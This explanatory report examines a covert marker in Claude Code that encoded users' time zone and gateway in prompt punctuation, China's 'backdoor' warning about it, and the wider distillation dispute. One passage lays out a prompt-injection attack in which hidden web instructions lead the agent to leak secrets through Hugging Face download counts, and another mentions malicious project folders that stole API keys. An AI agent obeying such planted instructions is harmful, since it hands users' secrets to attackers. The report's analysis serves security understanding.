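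The dates therefore suggest that release 2.1.198 removed the marker. They do not prove it, because Shihipar also said that the team had been meaning to remove the marker for a while, and it could have done so before 2.1.197 went out. The release notes for 2.1.198 list dozens of changes, down to a fix for table borders, but do not mention the marker. Penligent notes that Anthropic has never confirmed exactly which release removed all the relevant code. If it was 2.1.198, a company that upgraded only to 2.1.197 would still have had the marker on its computers.

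Developers could check their own copies by capturing a request and examining the date line as raw bytes, the numbers a computer uses to store text. Agentpedia lists the bytes as `27` for an ordinary apostrophe and `e2 80 99`, `ca bc` or `ca b9` for the three substitutes. An ordinary apostrophe does not prove that a version lacks the function, because the function also left the line unchanged for an unlisted gateway outside China. A more reliable test is to set the computer to Shanghai time and use any gateway other than Anthropic's own server. If the function is still there, the date will have slashes.

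## Whether the marker was a backdoor

By most technical definitions the marker was not a backdoor, because it gave nobody a way into the user's computer. The NVDB was on firmer ground about the secrecy: Claude Code did contain hidden code that reported something about its users, and Anthropic had not told them about it. The notice runs several allegations together, and they are easier to judge as five separate claims:

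1. Claude Code contained a monitoring mechanism.
2. The mechanism could send users' region and identity identifiers to a remote server.
3. It could do this without users' consent.
4. Such a mechanism is a backdoor.
5. The harm is serious.

### Definitions of a backdoor

The shortest official definition of a backdoor, from the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is "an undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system". The glossary also gives a narrower meaning, a malicious program that listens for commands on a network port.

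Another American government definition, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, puts less weight on access and describes a hidden mechanism, typically unauthorised, for circumventing security controls. MITRE, an American research organisation, combines the two ideas in *Backdoor*, an entry about attacks on spacecraft. It describes a covert path that bypasses authentication or similar checks so that an attacker can get back in at will.

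The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, has a looser definition for general readers. EFF's *Backdoor* defines a backdoor as any way into software or hardware that users generally cannot see, and adds that someone may create one to "access data without a user knowing about it".

The Chinese word *houmen* means "back door" and has much the same technical sense as the English term. China's state security authorities defined it in a safety notice of 21 July 2025, which 环球网 (Huanqiu, 2025) reported in *隐藏在暗处的“技术后门”或成失泄密导火索*. The notice describes a technical backdoor as usually a method of bypassing normal security checks to gain access to a program or system. One of its examples is a foreign product with a backdoor built in at the design stage. The manufacturer sends the product a signal that turns on its camera or microphone, or orders it to collect certain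 data and send it back. The NVDB used the same verb for "send back", *huichuan*, about Claude Code a year later, but in the 2025 example the manufacturer controls the device from outside.

The authorities also warned about remote access that manufacturers leave in their products for repairs, because someone else could take it over. So something can be a backdoor even if it was built with a good motive. The NVDB belongs to a different part of the government, and its notice does not show which definition it had in mind.

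Backdoors are easy to confuse with vulnerabilities, spyware and telemetry. A vulnerability is an exploitable flaw, usually an accidental one. Spyware secretly gathers information about a person or organisation and passes it to someone else. Telemetry is data that a program sends its maker about its use or the environment it runs in, and most commercial software sends some.

The definitions agree on three simple cases. The first is the telemetry that Anthropic documents for Claude Code. According to Penligent, it covers speed, reliability and patterns of use, excludes code and file paths, and can be turned off. The second is a security camera with a secret account that lets anyone who knows the password log in remotely. The third is a design program that quietly checks its serial number against a list of stolen licences and reports any match to its maker.

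| Definition | Documented telemetry | Secret login account | Undisclosed licence check | The marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undocumented access to a computer (NIST) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Hidden means of circumventing security controls (National Security Archive) | No | Yes | Only if it evades a control | Arguable |
| Covert path past authentication or other checks (MITRE) | No | Yes | No | No |
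| Getting round security checks to gain access (Huanqiu) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Access that users generally cannot see (EFF) | No | Yes | Arguable | Arguable |

The marker most resembles the licence check. In both cases the maker hides a test of whether the customer is breaking its rules, and the program reports the result. If the marker counts as a backdoor under the EFF's wording, then a great deal of commercial software contains backdoors too.

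### What the program monitored and sent

Claude Code did contain a monitoring mechanism, in a limited sense. Schmalbach found that the function took two inputs, the base URL and the computer's time zone. It did not read the user's source code or track what the user typed. The NVDB's word *jiankong* suggests surveillance, which is a strong term for checking two settings, but the program used them to classify users' connections and report the result.

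The claim about region is partly right. A computer's time zone is a setting and does not establish where the computer is. The function would have identified a programmer in Vancouver as being in China if they kept their laptop on Shanghai time to work with colleagues there, and would have missed a programmer in Shanghai whose laptop was set to Tokyo time. It also returned the same result for `Asia/Shanghai` and `Asia/Urumqi`, so Anthropic could not use it to distinguish the east coast from Xinjiang.

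Anthropic would normally learn more than this from a user's IP address, but a gateway hides that address. The marker restored a little of the lost information by giving Anthropic a hint that the user was in mainland China. Anthropic was presumably trying to find out the user's region.

The claim about identity is weaker, though the NVDB never explained what it meant by "identity identifiers". The marker identified the gateway only by category and did not name a person, an account or a device. Penligent also found no unique device identifier in the published code.

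The NVDB may have meant the user's email address, which the same request could include. If so, it was describing a different feature, unrelated to detecting Chinese users.

Part of the claim holds on a looser reading. Requests that reach Anthropic also carry an account credential, so the company could have labeled a particular customer "probably in China". Reuters translated the phrase as "identity-related identifiers", which fits this reading better than the original Chinese does. But when a request came through a transfer station, the account normally belonged to the station. The marker would then have helped Anthropic identify the reseller, but not the programmer who typed the request.

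### What users had agreed to

Claude Code gave no sign that it was marking a request. CNMO stressed that the program showed no pop-up or prompt, and Anthropic's release notes did not mention the marker. Agentpedia quotes a complaint on GitHub, where Anthropic takes bug reports for the program, that called the behaviour "unacceptable without explicit disclosure and user consent".

Anthropic had disclosed that it collected some of the data the marker used. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025), in the February version, lists "time zone setting" among the technical data the company receives automatically from a user's device, along with IP addresses and various identifiers. It also states that the company uses technical data to investigate abuse and violations of its rules. The version in force while the marker was active took effect on 12 January 2026. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026)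 describes that revision as minor, and a copy of the clause stored in May 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, still includes the time zone.

*Does Claude use my location*, a help page for Claude's consumer products, came closer to describing the marker's purpose. It explained that Anthropic uses the IP address "and other signals" to infer a user's country or region, partly to check compliance with its terms. Users could not turn this off. A subscriber who read the page would have known that Anthropic was looking for people in banned countries, but not that Claude Code was hiding a signal in the punctuation of its own instructions.

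The gateway check is harder to find in these documents. One commenter on Hacker News thought that users had consented to it through a clause on "usage information", which includes third-party services they interact with and the technology on their devices. A gateway could be such a service, but the clause is general enough to cover almost anything a program might report, and few readers would expect their gateway's address to be compared with a secret list. Another commenter replied that ordinary telemetry appears in a privacy policy and that customers can usually turn it off or block it with a firewall. Users could not turn the marker off, and could block it only by blocking or rewriting the request itself.

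The privacy policy also does not cover many of the people the check affected. It does not apply when Anthropic processes data on behalf of a business customer, such as when an employer supplies the account, and companies are among the main users of gateways. A different contract governs their data, and Penligent found no public explanation of how Anthropic classified the marker under such contracts. A transfer station's customers may have had no Anthropic account, in which case the station's operator, rather than the customers, had accepted Anthropic's terms.

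Anthropic did not claim to rely on consent for this kind of work. Its 2025 policy gives a legal basis for each use of personal data, and for preventing abuse it cites legal obligations and "legitimate interests", a ground in European data protection law that lets a company process some data without asking if it has a good enough reason. The company's log of later changes, up to January 2026, records no switch to consent. The NVDB was therefore right that users had not specifically agreed to the mechanism, but its notice does not address whether Anthropic legally needed their agreement.

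Anthropic's new privacy policy, which applied only to consumer accounts, happened to take effect on 8 July, the day of the warning. The company's summary of the changes covers connected apps, identity checks and research studies, but does not mention the marker.

### The case for and against the word

The strongest argument for calling the marker a backdoor concerns companies that control what data leaves their networks. Such a company might turn off telemetry, inspect outgoing requests and remove any field it does not want to share. Anthropic put its signal in a sentence, where these measures would probably miss it, and disguised the two lists. This comes close to a hidden mechanism for circumventing security controls.

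Penligent notes that online services routinely keep their fraud detection secret, and that customers generally understand a server may score their traffic. But it sees a separate question of trust when a program on the customer's own machine hides labels in its outgoing messages, because the customer is responsible for that machine and cannot control undisclosed data.

Hiding three bits in requests is more serious for Claude Code than it would be for a weather app, because Claude Code has much wider access. One commenter on Hacker News argued that Anthropic had shown it was willing to hide data in its traffic, and that nobody could be sure what else it was collecting.

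Anthropic can also send instructions to Claude Code. According to Antunovic's *Claude Code Has a Remote Instruction Channel*, the program sends a request to Anthropic's server before it does anything else, inserts the response into its system prompt, and refreshes it during a session. Because the program has access to the command line, the ability to change its instructions gives Anthropic much more power than the marker did. But Antunovic does not consider the channel a vulnerability in the traditional sense. It is separate from the marker, and the NVDB did not mention it.

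One argument against calling the marker a backdoor is that it lacked the feature most of the definitions share. Penligent checked it for the usual traits of a backdoor and found no way around a login, no remote command line, no hidden service waiting for connections, and no theft of files or passwords. The marker also gave Claude Code no new permissions. Any program a user runs can normally read the time zone and its own settings.

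According to MITRE, a backdoor's trigger can be a pattern of data hidden in routine traffic. The marker was such a pattern, but it travelled outwards and did not give anyone access when it arrived.

The argument about outgoing controls is better but still limited, because the marker didn't break through any barrier the company had put up. The company had already allowed the request and chosen the server that would receive it. The marker added at most three bits to a message that might contain thousands of lines of the company's code. It did evade the company's scrutiny, which is a fair complaint.

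Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, has faced American accusations of building backdoors into its products. The company complains in *What exactly is a backdoor?* that using the term for every security threat "dumbs down the conversation". It distinguishes legally required interception, supervised access for maintenance, and weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. Huawei has an obvious interest in a narrow definition, but the marker does not belong in any of its three groups.

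Some developers suspected a double standard. One wrote on Hacker News that if a Chinese program had secretly marked American users, the news would have been full of stories about Chinese espionage. That may well be true, and it is a good reason to take Chinese users' anger seriously. But the argument is about spying, and "spyware" fits the marker better than "backdoor" because the program secretly gathered information about its users' set-ups and passed it on. Even so, people usually keep that word for software whose main purpose is to spy, and the marker was a very small part of a tool that programmers had installed on purpose. "Covert signal" or "undisclosed telemetry" describes it without suggesting either a break-in or a spying program.

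### How serious the harm was

The most direct risk to users was losing their accounts. No published evidence links any particular closure to the marker, because nobody outside Anthropic knows what its servers did with the result. In principle, a reseller's customer could have lost access if Anthropic shut the reseller's account. A developer abroad whose employer used a gateway on the list could also have lost access.

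The marker was of little use to anyone else. A gateway's operator could read it, but could already see the customer's IP address and the full text of the request. Penligent considered it disproportionate for a company to replace all its developers' passwords and keys merely because they had installed an affected version.

The NVDB might have had a future danger in mind, as the word *yinhuan* allows. A company that hides one harmless signal could hide a harmful one later. But that reading does not fit well with the NVDB's advice, which let users upgrade to a newer version from the same company, because upgrading removes the code without changing the company's willingness to conceal things.

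A real vulnerability in Claude Code makes a useful comparison. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in the tool that fetches web pages. The tool normally needed permission to visit a new site, but Anthropic had approved the whole of Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models. An attacker could take advantage of this in three steps:

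1. The attacker hides instructions in something that Claude Code will read, such as a web page.
2. The instructions lead the model to look up a secret on the user's computer and then fetch particular files from the attacker's pages on Hugging Face.
3. Hugging Face counts each fetch as a download, and the attacker works out the secret from the counts.

For instance, the downloads could spell out a password if there were one page for every letter in every position. The flaw and the marker were both covert channels, but the flaw let an outsider choose what to steal, including files, command output and the settings where programs often keep passwords. The marker could express only eight fixed combinations, and an outsider could not make it carry anything else.

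The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.163. Releases from 2.1.91 until that fix contained both the flaw and the marker. INCIBE published its entry on 23 June, two weeks before the NVDB's warning. The flaw's severity score was 9.1 out of 10 ("critical") under one version of the standard scoring system and 6.0 ("medium") under a newer one. A formal score is still open to argument, but it comes with a description of what an attacker can do and what the attack requires.

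Earlier flaws in Claude Code were more serious. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) showed that a malicious project folder could make Claude Code run an attacker's commands or give away the user's Anthropic key. According to Penligent, an attacker could steal the key through the same base URL setting that triggered the marker. A file in the project pointed the setting at the attacker's server, and Claude Code could send the key there before asking whether the user trusted the project. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.0.65, well before the marker appeared.

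These flaws gave outsiders access that Anthropic never intended. Anthropic included the marker deliberately, which makes it a worse breach of trust, but it is much less dangerous as a security problem because it gave no one access. "The harm is serious" is therefore hard to defend as a technical rating.

### How security researchers classified it

Thereallo, who published the code, did not think the marker was malicious but called it "a weird choice for a developer tool that asks for trust". Thereallo objected to the concealment, arguing that Anthropic could have reported custom gateways in a labelled field and described the practice in its release notes. Thereallo said that hiding the marker made the company's other privacy promises harder to believe. Thereallo also thought the check would mostly catch ordinary developers with unusual set-ups, since a serious adversary could easily get round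 it.

Schmalbach reached a similar verdict after reproducing the function. Schmalbach thought the original Reddit post was right about the mechanism but used too broad a label. Schmalbach declined to call the marker proven spyware and preferred "covert route fingerprinting", meaning the program secretly identified the kind of path a request took. Khan, the researcher who checked three versions, described "a covert information channel embedded in system prompts", according to Agentpedia.

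Two security companies also chose narrower terms. Penligent called the marker a "covert classification channel" and said that no remote-control backdoor had been demonstrated, though it kept "backdoor" in its headline because readers were searching for the word. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026), published the day before the NVDB's notice, called the marker a hidden tracker. It advised worried developers to record which versions they were running, review updates before installing them and inspect the program's requests in a test environment.

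A backdoor is a way in, and whether a program contains one depends on its code. Nobody in these accounts who published an analysis of the marker's code found one. Agentpedia is therefore too generous to the NVDB when it treats "backdoor", like "spyware", as a claim about Anthropic's intent that outsiders cannot confirm.

Ordinary users were more divided over whether the marker mattered. Agentpedia found that the most popular Reddit thread on the subject had about 1,500 upvotes, but that only 73% of its votes were positive, an unusually low share for such a popular thread. The top comment, with more than 1,300 upvotes, pointed out that everyday software collects far more data.

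## Anthropic's explanation and its reply to Beijing

Anthropic first acknowledged the marker in a social media post by one of its engineers, about a week before the NVDB's warning. The company responded to the warning on 8 July with a different argument.

### The engineer's post

Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, responded on X around 1 July. Shihipar called the marker "an experiment we launched in March" to stop unauthorised resellers from abusing accounts and to protect Claude from distillation. In the post quoted by The Decoder, Shihipar wrote that the team had since put "stronger mitigations" in place and had "actually been meaning to take this down for a while". The team had now approved the removal, which would go out in the next day's release.

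Shihipar did not name the stronger measures. 屠 also noticed that the post gave no reason for keeping the check secret.

An experiment is usually a limited trial that produces a result. Shihipar reported no result, and developers found the check in every affected version they described examining, so Anthropic does not seem to have limited it to a small group of users. Outsiders cannot verify whether the team had long intended to remove it. Anthropic signed a release containing the marker on 29 June, the day before the exposure, but the claim is believable because software teams often leave old code in place for months.

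Anthropic did not immediately respond when Belanger asked for comment that week. But a spokesperson told The Washington Post, in remarks Belanger quotes, that distillation attacks threatened national security, and that this was why "we continue to speak openly about what we're seeing". The spokesperson was referring to the attacks, and Anthropic had said nothing about the marker until other people found it.

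### The reply to the notice

After the NVDB published a notice telling users in China to uninstall Claude Code, Anthropic said those users were never supposed to have it, Chow reported. A spokesperson said the company's policies had always prohibited access from China, according to All About Industries' *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code*. Anthropic also repeated Shihipar's account of an experimental measure against abuse, according to Quartz. It disputed the word "backdoor", eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* (2026) noted.

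Anthropic gave its most detailed description to the news agency AFP, saying that the mechanism checked the device's time zone and whether a request went through a domain tied to an unsupported region or a known problematic entity. This matches what the developers had found in the code but omits the concealment, which they objected to most.

Anthropic's point about the ban has some merit, since people who used a foreign phone number and a VPN to get around the restrictions have little reason to complain that the company was looking for them. But they didn't agree to a hidden check by breaking the terms of service, and the ban doesn't determine whether the code was a backdoor.

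The reply also does not account for people outside China. For example, a European company whose gateway had an address on Alibaba's cloud might have been a paying customer that had broken no rules.

### What Anthropic did not explain

Anthropic did not describe in either statement what its servers did with the marker. It did not say whether a marked request could close an account automatically or only alerted an investigator, how many requests were marked, whether it stored the results with customers' account records, or how long it kept them. Anthropic removed the code from new releases but has not said whether it deleted any of the information it had already collected over three months.

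Storage matters because a company can identify people by combining small technical details. When Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distillation in February 2026, it said that request metadata (information about a request other than its content) had let it trace accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and had matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot AI. The marker did not exist yet. Anthropic could have used it in the same way later, but there is no evidence that it did.

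Malwarebytes noted on 7 July that Anthropic had not published a detailed post-mortem explaining what went wrong and whom it affected. A week later, eWeek found that no public independent audit had settled the dispute. Anthropic does not appear to have published a full technical account since.

### The distillation accusations

The marker appeared soon after Anthropic made its first public accusations on 23 February 2026, when it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek, for example, had allegedly prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which produces material for training another model to reason. Anthropic also said that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

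The marker had already been in Claude Code for ten weeks when the United States restricted access to Anthropic's models on 12 June, so the restrictions could not have prompted it, although Malwarebytes suggested they may have.

Anthropic made its accusation against Alibaba in a letter dated 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, two senators on the Senate Banking Committee. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported the letter's contents two weeks later. Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June to extract Claude's capabilities. It called this the largest known attack of its kind on the company.

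In September, Anthropic widened the accusations to seven Chinese companies. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Alibaba campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in June | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 28.8 million, 22 April to 5 June | Over 151 million, May to July |
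| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | None | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | None | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | None | No total given |
| Zhipu | None | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | None | None | No total given |

The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they should not be added together.

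Alibaba did not immediately respond to Freifeld's request for comment, and Quartz reported on 9 July that Alibaba had still not publicly answered the accusation. Freifeld's article includes no response from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax to the February claims, and Anthropic's publications include no replies from the companies it accused.

All these numbers come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders cannot inspect. The company also has a political interest in them, because it has long supported restricting exports of advanced chips to China and argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for doing so.

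Some independent evidence suggests that distillation took place. Belanger, citing The Washington Post, describes research from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences that found substantial signs of distillation, mainly from American models, in most of the Chinese models it tested. One of Alibaba's Qwen models repeatedly appeared to mimic Claude and sometimes identified itself as Claude. The research makes the general accusation more credible, but it cannot confirm how many accounts or exchanges were involved, and a model could pick up some of this behavior from Claude's writing on the public internet.

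### How a hidden signal could help

A transfer station hides its customers' network addresses, but it has to pass on the text of their requests for the model to answer them. A signal in that text can therefore get through when other clues do not.

Suppose a station registers an account in the name of a design studio in Osaka. Anthropic sees a Japanese payment card, a Japanese network address and a stream of programming work, but forty programmers share the account, most of them in mainland China. The marker puts slashes in the date and a curly apostrophe in "Today's" in many of their requests, which together indicate a Chinese time zone and a listed gateway. A few such requests might come from an employee on a business trip, but thousands of them day after day would suggest that the studio is a reseller.

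The same clue could also help detect distillation, because Anthropic says laboratories spread their requests across many accounts. The June figures for Alibaba average about 26 exchanges per account per day, if every account was active throughout. One programmer using Claude Code could easily produce that many. The real rate was probably higher, since Anthropic closes accounts and the operators replace them, but volume alone would not always identify an account used for distillation. A mark shared by hundreds of accounts could help show that they were connected.

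Anthropic says the two problems in Shihipar's post are closely connected. In September it alleged that SenseTime had trained on transcripts bought from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations with Claude. It also accused MiniMax of setting up a reselling service through a shell company that sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. If this is right, stopping resellers would also cut off a source of training data.

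The September accusations also suggest why Claude Code looked for "deepseek" in a gateway's address. Anthropic said DeepSeek identified customers using its models through Claude Code and similar tools, and secretly forwarded some of their requests to Claude. It accused Moonshot of forwarding almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If DeepSeek passed on the system prompt unchanged, the marker would have reached Anthropic with it.

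This is only a possible use. Anthropic's count for DeepSeek covers two weeks in July, when new releases no longer contained the marker, and its account of the distillation campaigns does not mention it. Laboratories can also send prompts to Claude with their own scripts instead of Claude Code, and those requests would never have carried the marker. The marker was therefore better suited to finding resellers than distillers.

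It was also one of several measures. Part of Claude Code's source code leaked at the end of March, and the developer alex000kim (2026) found that it could inject fake tools into requests to spoil the data of anyone copying Claude's behaviour. About ten days before the leak, according to alex000kim, Anthropic had used legal threats to make OpenCode, a rival coding tool, remove a feature that let people log in with their Claude accounts. Third-party tools had been getting Anthropic's Opus model at cheap subscription rates.

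### Whether the check had to be secret

Thereallo accepted that Anthropic had a good reason to look for resellers and distillation, but wanted the check to be openly documented. LegitMichel777 went further and called the hidden transmission "a fundamental violation of user trust".

Documenting the check, however, would have shown resellers from the first day how to evade it. The marker depended on two settings that the user controls, so a station could have defeated it by telling customers to set their computers to Singapore time and giving its gateway a new address. Thereallo lists other ways around it, such as altering the program file. The hidden check lasted from 2 April to 30 June before anyone exposed it.

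Critics also object that a skilled adversary could easily evade the marker, but a weak check can still catch people who do not know about it. Many resellers are small operations looking for quick money, and even a careful laboratory might have one employee who forgets to change a setting. Anthropic has published no figures, so it is impossible to judge whether the marker caught enough people to justify the secrecy.

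Anthropic also had little reason to expect the marker to stay secret. The source code leak had led programmers to read Claude Code closely, and the company released the first version with the marker two days after alex000kim published those findings.

Anthropic could have told customers that Claude Code checks for unauthorised gateways and reports the result, while keeping the list of domains and the reporting method secret. The drawback is that some resellers would have gone looking for the check. But customers would have known it existed, and a company with strict rules about outgoing data could have asked about it before installing the program.

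Antiy, the Chinese security company, proposes four tests for such a measure. Users should know which signals the program adds, the method should be proportionate to the aim, the program should collect no more than it needs, and people should be able to see and correct a mistaken decision. The marker did fairly well on the third test, since it collected only three bits per request. It failed the first and therefore the fourth, because people cannot correct a label they do not know they have. Antiy regards using time zones to enforce regional rules as within reasonable expectations. It objected to the marker because Anthropic put the result where users could not see it.

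Anthropic had faced a similar complaint weeks earlier. WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* reported that the company had planned to limit, without telling users, how well its Claude Fable 5 model could help develop competing AI models. After researchers objected, Anthropic kept the limits but promised to make them visible. It could likewise have kept the marker and told users about it.

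By September, Anthropic was publicly describing its defences against distillation. They included software that detects attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, summaries that replace the full reasoning in its answers, and identity checks for accounts that appear to be resold or used from China. The company did not reveal exactly which signals trigger an identity check. It could have described the marker at the same level of detail, so the need to keep resellers from learning what the marker looks for justifies hiding the list of domains but not the marker's existence.

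The issue may come up again. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic told investors in the filing for its stock market listing that future American rules could require it to add technical controls on access.

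## What Chinese firms and developers were told, and what they did

The NVDB asked organisations and users in China to check their machines for Claude Code, remove or upgrade the affected versions, and control how development tools connect to outside servers. A small company could do the first two in an afternoon. Controlling connections is much more work, but would do more to protect a company's code.

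### The recommendations in practice

To check its machines, a company has to find every copy of Claude Code and note the version. This is easy on a single laptop, where typing `claude --version` shows it. It is harder across a company because programmers often install such tools without asking the IT department, and shared servers that test code automatically may hold more copies. Some staff in China may also have kept quiet about using Claude Code because they had bought access from a reseller.

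The second recommendation applies only to machines with an affected version of Claude Code, and it lets users either uninstall the program or upgrade it. Uninstalling ends all contact with Anthropic through Claude Code, while upgrading removes the marker but leaves the program still sending source code to a model abroad.

The third recommendation covers development tools in general, including Chinese ones. In CNMO's published wording, it applies to "core business network segments" (*hexin yewu wangduan*). A segment is a separated part of a company's network, such as the part that runs a bank's payment system. Controlling outbound connections there usually means setting a firewall to allow only approved destinations. Monitoring traffic means recording where connections go and how much data they carry, so staff can investigate anything unusual. The NVDB did not ask for either measure on ordinary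 office networks.

It also gave no advice on how to judge a coding tool before installing it. eWeek suggests that companies document what data a tool collects about location, identity, networks and code, where it goes, whether they can turn the collection off, and how the maker will announce new monitoring. Between April and June, reading Anthropic's documentation would not have been enough to answer these questions correctly for Claude Code.

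### A team using version 2.1.150

Suppose ten programmers in Hangzhou use version 2.1.150, which is in the affected range. Their laptops are set to Shanghai time, and they reach Claude through a transfer station whose address is on neither of the marker's two lists. Their requests therefore contain a date with slashes and an ordinary apostrophe.

The manager checks the machines and finds ten affected copies. The check does not change what is in the requests. The version number also doesn't show whether a copy connects through a transfer station, which is the bigger risk to the team's code. Someone would have to look at the base URL setting to find out, and the NVDB did not suggest doing so.

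Uninstalling Claude Code stops the marker and prevents the program from sending any more files. It does not recall earlier requests or delete the station's logs. The team can still use its credit with the station, so a programmer could enter the same address and key in a different coding tool.

Upgrading to version 2.1.198 or later should restore the hyphens in the dates, but version 2.1.197 may not be enough. The team's source code would still go to the same station. The NVDB did not mention that upgrading also removes a flaw in version 2.1.150 that let attackers smuggle out secrets through Hugging Face, which Anthropic fixed in 2.1.163. The team may need a VPN to get the new version, because updates do not pass through the station.

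**Controlling and monitoring connections.** If the laptops are on a core network, a rule that blocks Anthropic's servers will not affect the team's requests, because they go to the transfer station's address. A list of approved destinations would block them, and Claude Code would stop working. Monitoring would probably miss the marker. The connection to the station is normally encrypted, so the company can see only the destination and the amount of data. Even if the company decrypted the traffic, a filter for passwords or customer records would not flag a date with slashes. But monitoring might well detect ten laptops sending large amounts of text to an unfamiliar server, which could lead the company to the station.

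A company that ran its own gateway could also remove the marker by rewriting the date line in each request before forwarding it, without changing anything on its laptops.

### Advice to upgrade a forbidden product

A company in Shanghai that chose to upgrade would be following a Chinese ministry's advice and breaking Anthropic's terms at the same time.

The most likely explanation is that the NVDB was following routine. Warnings about software flaws usually end by telling users to install the latest version, and the NVDB treated the marker as such a flaw. A Chinese ministry also has no reason to enforce an American company's terms of service. The government had largely tolerated the resellers, and telling users only to uninstall Claude Code would have taken a popular tool away from many Chinese programmers. There is no evidence that the NVDB considered this, but its wording left them free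 to keep using the tool.

Upgrading may not have helped Chinese users stay hidden. If Anthropic's newer measures are as strong as Shihipar suggested, users with the latest version could be easier to detect than before. If those measures run on Anthropic's servers, the installed version doesn't affect whether users are detected.

### Alibaba's ban

Alibaba announced a ban on Claude Code in an internal memo on 2 July, six days before the NVDB's notice. Shen reported the memo's contents the next day in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Alibaba wrote that Claude Code had recently been found to carry "back-door risks" and that, after an evaluation, it had added the tool to "a list of high-risk software with security vulnerabilities". All staff would have to stop using it in the office from 10 July, without the option of upgrading. Alibaba recommended its own coding platform, Qoder,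 as the replacement.

Reports differ on how far the ban went. Shen mentions only Claude Code. An insider quoted in Caixin's *Alibaba bans staff from using Anthropic AI tools over security concerns* (2026) said employees had to uninstall Anthropic's models and agent products and switch to Qoder. *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code after an alleged hidden China-detection backdoor* (Tom's Hardware), which relies on Chinese reports, lists the Sonnet, Opus and Fable model families. These models run on servers, so "uninstalling" them presumably means staff may not use them through other programs either.

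eWeek presents the ban as an example of how quickly a disputed warning can change a company's policy. But the NVDB's warning cannot have prompted a decision that Alibaba had already announced. Alibaba was responding to what developers had found.

The company also had legal reasons to act. According to Belanger, a source told Reuters that Alibaba could face legal and compliance risks if Anthropic caught it breaking the terms of service, whereas individuals could get round the restrictions without much fear of consequences. Anthropic had accused operators linked to Alibaba of distillation only weeks earlier, so this was a bad time for staff to be caught using Claude. The marker made them more likely to be caught because `alibaba-inc.com` was on its list of domains.

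The AI expert Guo Tao said that Alibaba had previously encouraged staff to use both Chinese and foreign tools, and that its programmers often used Claude Code (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Alibaba Is Said to Ban Staff From Using Claude Code*). Guo believes the distillation accusation and Anthropic's targeting of Chinese users convinced Alibaba that its research data could leak or be traced.

Alibaba also stood to gain commercially. 虎嗅网's *Claude Code安全漏洞加速国产AI编程工具替代进程，阿里Qoder等受益* (2026), an analysis for investors, points out that moving tens of thousands of Alibaba's developers to Qoder would test the product on real work and help sell it to other companies. Alibaba had security, legal and business reasons for a ban, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered most.

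### Ant Group and other companies

Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate that runs Alipay, had given its employees business accounts for Claude through an entity in Singapore, according to unnamed people cited by CNMO. Unlike with a transfer station, the company got its accounts from Anthropic, and no reseller handled its code. Anthropic closed this route in September 2025, when it extended its ban to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. CNMO does not date the arrangement, so Ant Group may have ended it before then. CNMO also does not report whether Ant Group banned Claude Code after the marker came to light.

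No other large Chinese company or state-owned firm is publicly known to have banned Claude Code in response to the notice. This is weak evidence that none did, because companies rarely publish their lists of forbidden software. Alibaba's decision became public only because insiders spoke to reporters, who also obtained a copy of the memo.

Other regulators do not appear to have followed with their own orders, but state media took up the subject. *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI* (2026), an editorial in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, argued that China could not be secure without "independent and controllable capabilities" throughout its hardware and software supply chains. This went well beyond the NVDB's advice, which allowed people to keep using Claude Code.

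Technology companies had been steering their programmers towards in-house tools long before the marker. According to BestHub's *Why Another Tech Giant Is Banning the Cursor AI Coding Tool*, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, told staff in May 2025 that it would phase out Cursor, Windsurf and similar outside tools, and promoted its own assistant, Trae. In November 2025, Amazon told its engineers to prioritise its own tool, Kiro. Alibaba might eventually have moved its programmers to its own tool, Qoder, even if nobody had found the marker.

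Account suspensions were a more pressing problem for many Chinese developers than the notice. Chen reports that, from late June, many users complained that Anthropic had suspended their accounts without warning. Tom's Hardware says that a check triggered by a proxy looked to them like a tool built to track them down. There is much less evidence of what they thought of the NVDB's advice, because coverage of it mostly quoted lawyers, analysts and company insiders.

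### Chinese coding tools after the notice

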